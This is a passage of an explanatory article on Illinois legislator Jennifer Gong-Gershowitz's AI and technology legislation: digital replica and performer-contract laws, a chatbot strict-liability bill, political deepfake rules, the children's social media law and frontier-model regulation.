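He then asked whether the rapper Kendrick Lamar "could be sued" for putting a digital imitation of his rival Drake on a song in which the two trade insults. He also asked about a cousin who thinks a replica copies her style, and about a digital cowboy who resembles Clint Eastwood's screen persona. According to the Illinois House transcript, Gong-Gershowitz did not answer yes or no. She said that the definition came from existing court rulings and that she would need more facts. She added that using AI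 to recreate someone's voice without permission should not be allowed unless an exception applies, such as parody, satire or criticism. WGIL reported only this last part, which makes her answer sound firmer than it was.

Judging by the text of the law, Lamar would probably be safe. A recognizable copy of Drake's voice would count as a digital replica, and Lamar would know that Drake had not agreed to it. But there is a strong argument that a song mocking a rival is criticism or parody, which the law exempts even if some listeners are fooled. The other two examples are easier because the definition covers a particular person's voice, image or likeness, not a general style or a type of character.

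In the real feud, Drake released a track in April 2024 with AI imitations of the voices of Tupac Shakur and Snoop Dogg. He withdrew it after Shakur's estate threatened to sue. Shakur died in 1996, too early for the 50-year rule in Illinois. His estate might still have tried to use the new ban on knowing distribution if it had been in force, because the act counts dead people as individuals and the ban has no cutoff date of its own.

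Ugaste also asked about fiction that looks authentic, such as a television series in which Richard Nixon announces a mission to Jupiter. Gong-Gershowitz said the law was meant to exclude such portrayals. Her answer could matter in court, because judges sometimes consult floor debates when a law's wording is unclear.

### Contracts that let a company clone a worker

Gong-Gershowitz's House Bill 4762, the Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, addresses contracts that allow digital replicas of performers. A performer who has signed such a contract has usually given consent, so House Bill 4875 would not help her. Gong-Gershowitz told WGIL that the act "ensures that you don't unknowingly sign away your right to control your identity."

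The act covers contracts for personal or professional services, so it is not limited to entertainers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0830*, a contract term is unenforceable only if all three of these conditions are met:

1. The term allows a digital replica of the person's voice or likeness to replace work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. The term does not describe the intended uses of the replica in a reasonably specific way.
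3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the terms in a written agreement, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly covers digital replicas.

Suppose a voice actor signs a contract in September 2024 to record an audiobook. One clause lets the studio clone her voice "for any purpose," including reading later books she would otherwise have recorded herself. She has no lawyer or union. All three conditions are met, so the studio cannot enforce the clause. The table changes one fact at a time.

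| Change to the example | Does the clause survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The studio may use the clone only to test its software, and she still records every book | Yes | The clone does not replace her work |
| The clause limits the clone to reading two named sequels | Yes | The description is reasonably specific |
| Her lawyer negotiates the cloning terms, and the contract is in writing | Yes | She had legal help with the replica rights |
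| Her lawyer negotiates only her fee | Probably not | The lawyer did not negotiate the replica rights |
| Her union's agreement expressly covers digital replicas | Yes | The union agreement protects her |
| She has a union, but its agreement does not mention replicas | No | Membership alone is not enough |
| She signed in July 2024 | Yes | The act covers only agreements made after August 9, 2024 |

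The act therefore protects people from signing a vague clause without help, but it does not guarantee them a good deal. It still allows a clause that lets the studio use the digital replica "for any purpose" if a lawyer negotiated it, and it allows a clear clause even if the actor had no help and gets no extra pay.

As Gong-Gershowitz first filed it, the bill also applied to existing contracts and required companies to notify workers in writing about any unenforceable term. Her committee removed both provisions in March 2024, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 4762* (2024). The Senate later loosened the second condition, which had required a contract to "clearly define and detail all" proposed uses. No one voted against the bill in either chamber, and it took effect when Pritzker signed it on August 9, 2024.

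### The 2025 revision

A year later, House Bill 3178 narrowed the contract law. Edly-Allen said the wording had the approval of both SAG-AFTRA, the main union for American screen and voice actors, and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios (Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus, 2025). Gong-Gershowitz said the bill brought the law up to date with new standards in other states and was a step toward a national standard. California had passed a very similarly worded law in 2024.

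The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0282* made three main changes. First, a clause that meets all three conditions is now unenforceable only for new performances by the replica that the company records on or after January 1, 2026. If the studio had used the voice actor's clone to record one book in 2025 and another in 2026, she could challenge the clause only over the second book.

Second, a vague description no longer makes a clause unenforceable if the studio's use fits both the terms of the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original recording. A studio could probably rely on this to correct a mispronounced name in the audiobook she recorded, but it would have a harder time defending a whole new book. The law does not define "fundamental character," so courts may have to decide how much a studio can change.

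Third, the law now states that the rest of the contract is unaffected, including any promise of exclusivity. If the voice actor had promised not to let other companies clone her voice, she would still have to keep that promise even if the studio could not use the clone.

The bill passed the House 114–0 and the Senate 58–0, according to Plural Policy's *HB 3178* (2025). Pritzker signed it on August 15, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

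## Chatbots, political deepfakes and children's social media, 2025 to 2026

Gong-Gershowitz's earlier AI laws mostly dealt with people who misuse the technology to imitate someone. In 2026 she turned to the companies that run chatbots and social media platforms, and she gained a new post in which to do this work.

### The AI working group

Early that year, House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch set up the House Democratic AI Working Group to shape the party's AI bills, and Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz announced that she would chair it. She said she wanted to protect residents' rights "while ensuring the future is built in Illinois."

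The group cannot approve or reject bills because it is not a formal House committee. On May 4 it held a hearing on four bills, according to Illinois House Democrats. Two were Gong-Gershowitz's, on chatbots and political deepfakes. Daniel Didech's House Bill 4705 would require safety plans from large AI developers, and Maura Hirschauer's House Bill 5756 would make online retailers disclose when they use personal data to charge some customers more.

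On November 4, Gong-Gershowitz and Didech were among 26 House Democrats who signed a letter calling for new leadership, according to *26 House Democrats sign letter demanding new House Speaker* (Miller, 2026). The signers wrote that each had their own reasons, and the letter did not mention AI. Speaker Welch announced the next day that he would not seek another term in the post. He plans to give it up early in 2027, and possible successors were still emerging on November 9, according to *Arlington Heights' Canty among names floated for new Illinois House speaker* (Pearson and Gorner, 2026). The next Speaker could keep the group, give it a new chair or drop it, but no plans for it are public yet.

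### Chatbots as products

House Bill 5044, the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have made chatbot companies pay for injuries their chatbots cause, even if the companies had been careful. Lawyers call this strict liability, and Illinois already applies a form of it to products such as cars.

Suppose a man misses two days of blood pressure tablets and asks a chatbot whether he can take three at once. It tells him this is safe. He takes them, faints and breaks his hip.

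Under ordinary negligence law, he would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this led to his fall. The company could answer that doctors had tested the chatbot on thousands of medical questions and that it told users to check with a pharmacist. If a jury thought that was reasonable care, he would lose, even though the advice was wrong. He would also have trouble proving carelessness, because the company holds most of the evidence about how it built and tested the chatbot.

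Under House Bill 5044, the testing would not be a defense. The man would have to prove that he used the chatbot and that it caused his injury. The company could still dispute the cause, for example by showing that he had swallowed the tablets before he asked. If he won, he could recover his actual losses and lawyers' fees, and the judge could order the company to change the chatbot. If he had found it on a pharmacy's website, he could sue the pharmacy too, because the bill covers anyone who makes a chatbot available.

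The bill does not make clear whether a chatbot must be defective for its provider to be liable. In an ordinary Illinois product case, the injured person must show that the product was unreasonably dangerous, so a knife maker is not liable every time a cook cuts a finger. One sentence of the bill treats chatbots like products in other liability cases, which suggests that the same limit applies. The next sentence makes the provider liable for "any injury it causes a user." If the chatbot had given correct advice and the man had suffered a rare reaction, he would probably lose under the first sentence but could win under the second.

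Gong-Gershowitz argues that "an AI chatbot is a product" and that its maker should meet the same standard as the maker of any other dangerous product. In the Chicago Sun-Times' *State lawmakers want to rein in artificial intelligence. Here's how* (2026), she said that a person who noticed signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis in someone might refer them to a professional, but that chatbots tend to validate whatever a user says, "even if it is wrong or dangerous." A more general argument for strict liability is that a company can find and fix a fault, and spread the cost of injuries across its customers, far more easily than one injured person can.

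Opponents have published little about this bill, perhaps because it stopped so early, but its breadth is an obvious problem. It covers any "algorithmic, or automated system" that simulates conversation, so a volunteer who posts a free chatbot online would face the same liability as a company worth billions. Providers might also refuse to answer health questions altogether. That would prevent some injuries but hurt people who get good advice from chatbots and can't easily see a doctor.

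Free speech is another difficulty. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, because the ideas in a book are not a product. A chatbot company could argue the same about its answers, but a chatbot responds to one person's situation, which a book can't do. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Courts may therefore achieve some of the bill's aims without it.

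The Sun-Times also reported that the bill would create liability when a criminal uses a chatbot to do wrong. As filed, however, the bill lets only an injured user sue, so a person cheated by a fraudster who used a chatbot would have no claim under it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026) shows that she filed the bill on February 4 and that it reached her Judiciary – Civil Committee a month later. It went back to the Rules Committee on March 27 without a recorded vote. As chair, she could have called a vote. She has not publicly explained why she didn't, but she may have lacked support or wanted more time. She still promoted the bill at the May hearing, but it was not among the AI measures she said had passed that spring. Unless both chambers pass it first, it will expire when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

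### Deepfakes in political advertising

Her 2024 law on digital replicas exempts political campaigns. House Bill 4557, the Digital Forgeries in Politics Act, would cover them, but accounts of it differ. Illinois House Democrats said it would set disclosure rules for political advertisements that use manipulated images, video or audio. The Chicago Sun-Times reported that it would ban campaigns from making negative deepfakes of an opponent that might sway voters in the 90 days before an election.

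Suppose a campaign runs an advertisement two months before an election in which its opponent's cloned voice promises to close the local hospital. A disclosure rule would probably still let the campaign run it with a label, while a ban would not. Without either, the opponent could sue for defamation, but the case would almost certainly outlast the election. Gong-Gershowitz told the Sun-Times that candidates have no time to "correct the record" so close to a vote.

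The main objection is that the First Amendment protects political speech, including much that is false, more strongly than almost any other kind. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds. Requiring a label burdens speech less than a ban and would have a better chance in court, though a large enough label can ruin a joke or parody.

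The bill was still pending in mid-May 2026, and Gong-Gershowitz did not list it among the measures that passed before the summer. It was therefore probably not in force for the November elections.

### The children's social media law

In 2025 Gong-Gershowitz sponsored House Bill 3304 on age assurance, which means finding out whether a user is a child, but the bill stalled. Governor Pritzker proposed a social media bill in his February 2026 budget address, according to the Daily Herald's *State lawmakers pass bill limiting social media feeds for children*, and she became chief sponsor of that bill, House Bill 5511.

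Most reports call it the Children's Social Media Safety Act. The official name is the Illinois General Assembly's *Children's Online Social Media Safety Act*. It lets children of any age use social media but changes what the apps may do, in four steps:

1. An adult who sets up a phone, tablet or computer enters the main user's age or birth date. No one has to show identification.
2. The device converts this into an age range: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
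3. When the user downloads or opens a social media app, the company behind the app must ask the device for the age range. The device sends the range without the birth date, after the user agrees to share it with that company.
4. If the user is under 18, the company must apply a set of limits on that device.

The table gives the main limits.

| Feature | Rule for users under 18 | Who can change it |
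|---|---|---|
| Feed | No posts chosen by using the child's data or past activity | A parent, by giving verified consent |
| Notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., except for direct messages | A parent, by giving verified consent |
| Precise location | Hidden from other users | The child, for a specific person |
| Messages from adults | Blocked | The child, for a specific adult |
| Videos that play automatically | Off at the start | The law does not specify |

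A 14-year-old could still see posts from accounts she follows, the results of her own searches and the next video in a series, but a platform could not show her a stream of dance videos just because she had lingered over one the day before. Parents and older teenagers can override the default privacy settings, including those on location and messages.

The law has gaps. A child who sets up her own phone can enter a false age. The law also does not specify what happens if a teenager refuses to share the age range. A company that should know from other information that she is under 18 must still apply the limits, but one without such information could probably treat her as an adult.

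Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a court can impose a penalty of $50,000 for each violation. *Pritzker signs law regulating how social media platforms interact with children* (Szalinski, 2026) gave lower fines of up to $2,500 per child, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional. Those figures match the version the House passed in April, which the Senate replaced. The law takes effect on January 1, 2028, when new devices must ask for an age. Device makers have until July 1 of that year to add the question to older devices, and social media companies must start requesting age ranges by the same date.

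Gong-Gershowitz and her caucus have described the law in ways that are hard to reconcile. When Pritzker signed it, Illinois House Democrats announced that it would let parents manage the types of content their children see and require parental consent for in-app purchases. But Szalinski reported that in April Gong-Gershowitz had told the House that the bill included no content moderation and that children "can still see the same content." Her account is closer to the text. The February version required parents to approve a child's financial transactions, but the final law only limits gifts of money between users and lets parents cap them.

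### The votes and the objections

The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5511* (2026) records a 13–7 vote in her committee in March and an 82–27 vote in the House on April 16. Nine Republicans voted yes. Others said they liked the idea but wanted changes in the Senate. The Senate rewrote the bill twice and passed it 57–0 on June 1, and the House accepted the changes 113–0 the same day. Two Republicans joined as House sponsors just before that vote, including Dan Ugaste, who had questioned her about Kendrick Lamar two years earlier. Pritzker signed the bill on July 31.

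The ACLU, the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, the Motion Picture Association and the technology lobby group TechNet opposed the final version. Two other groups, which asked Pritzker for a veto, made the fullest case against it.

NetChoice (2026), whose members include Google and Meta, argued that the law violates the First Amendment. It said age checks restrict minors' access to lawful speech, and cited a 2011 Supreme Court ruling against a California ban on selling violent video games to children. It also said choosing what goes in a feed is a form of editing, which the court discussed in *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024, and that Illinois was forcing platforms to show posts in chronological order.

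The first argument is weaker against this law than against a ban, because a child can still open the app and find the same posts. The second is more serious, but NetChoice overstated it. The court in *Moody* expressly left open the question of feeds that respond only to users' behavior, which are the Illinois law's main target. The law also does not require chronological order. A platform could probably show every child the day's most popular videos, since that list would not depend on anyone's personal data.

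NetChoice also complained that senators had changed key definitions on May 30, two days before the final votes. It wrongly claimed that the amendment was the first to define a "covered platform." The February version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Children's Social Media Safety Act* (2026) had already defined the term, but the wording had changed, and companies had little time to study it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was more worried about privacy and vulnerable children. In *IL H.B. 5511* (2026), it warned that companies afraid of penalties would start checking identity documents or scanning faces. The final law makes that less likely, since a company may rely on the device's signal and does not have to verify anyone's age. Parental consent is a bigger privacy problem, because a company has to confirm that the person consenting is the parent.

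EFF also argued that some children, such as those in foster care or living with relatives, have no one who can easily give consent. Gong-Gershowitz knows this difficulty well from her work on guardianship. Under the bill, though, a child without a consenting adult can still use the app, but without a personalized feed or late-night alerts. EFF objected, too, on behalf of the volunteers who build free operating systems, many of which have no user accounts. The duty to ask for an age applies only where a device has an account setup feature, so systems without one appear to be exempt. A small nonprofit project whose system does have one would still have to comply. EFF wrongly told Pritzker that the bill would let private individuals sue.

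Gong-Gershowitz replied that the bill targets a harmful design feature and leaves content alone. On the House floor, she said she doubted that social media companies would ever be neutral about a law they had to obey. She has also argued that a single age check on the device gives parents more control, according to The Center Square's *Free speech issues raised as calls come for Pritzker to veto* (2026). The governor's office told lawmakers that the wording followed laws that had survived court challenges in other states. That claim has some support, since in September 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of its law on addictive feeds.

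Some privacy advocates backed her. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) praised the law in *Illinois Governor Signs Age-Appropriate Design Code into Law* (2026). The law resembles a model bill that EPIC had published earlier that year.

How much the law will help children is less certain. Gong-Gershowitz said "the research is clear" that unrestricted social media has harmed them, but researchers still disagree. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2023 that existing studies did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Social media may still badly harm some children, plausibly through lost sleep, so the limit on night-time alerts seems easier to justify than the limit on feeds.

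No lawsuit against the Illinois law was publicly known by early December 2026. One may well follow, because NetChoice sued New York and Vermont over their children's online laws in November, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*. An industry group sued Illinois in September over separate taxes on digital advertising and social media, according to Law360's *Lawsuits Challenge New Ill. Taxes On Digital Ads, Social Media*.

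### Frontier models and her views on AI risk

Senate Bill 315, which Pritzker signed in July, regulates frontier models, the most capable AI systems, which developers train with very large amounts of computing power. It requires these developers to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits every year, according to Armentrout in *Pritzker assembling Illinois Artificial Intelligence Cabinet to assess possible AI threats*. The plans must address "catastrophic risk," which includes a model helping someone make a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Didech was the main House sponsor. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, supported the proposal, and several large technology companies opposed it. Gong-Gershowitz's office said in *Gong-Gershowitz Passes Responsible Budget, Raises New Artificial Intelligence Guardrails, Protects Consumers* (2026) that she "guided"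 the bill through the legislature as chair of the working group. She led the hearing where Didech's similar House bill was discussed, but no clear independent account describes what else she did for the Senate bill.

She has said little in public about catastrophic AI risk. At the May hearing, the phrase "catastrophic outcomes" came from Didech. When she became chair, she said AI could bring "countless breakthroughs" but could also undermine fair elections and seriously harm individuals. Her bills address those two dangers.

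She has said even less about federal attempts to block state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Her closest comment came at the end of the spring session, when she complained that "our federal leadership stands by" as technology evolves. She was criticizing Washington for doing too little, and she did not mention the task force or that it might challenge Illinois.
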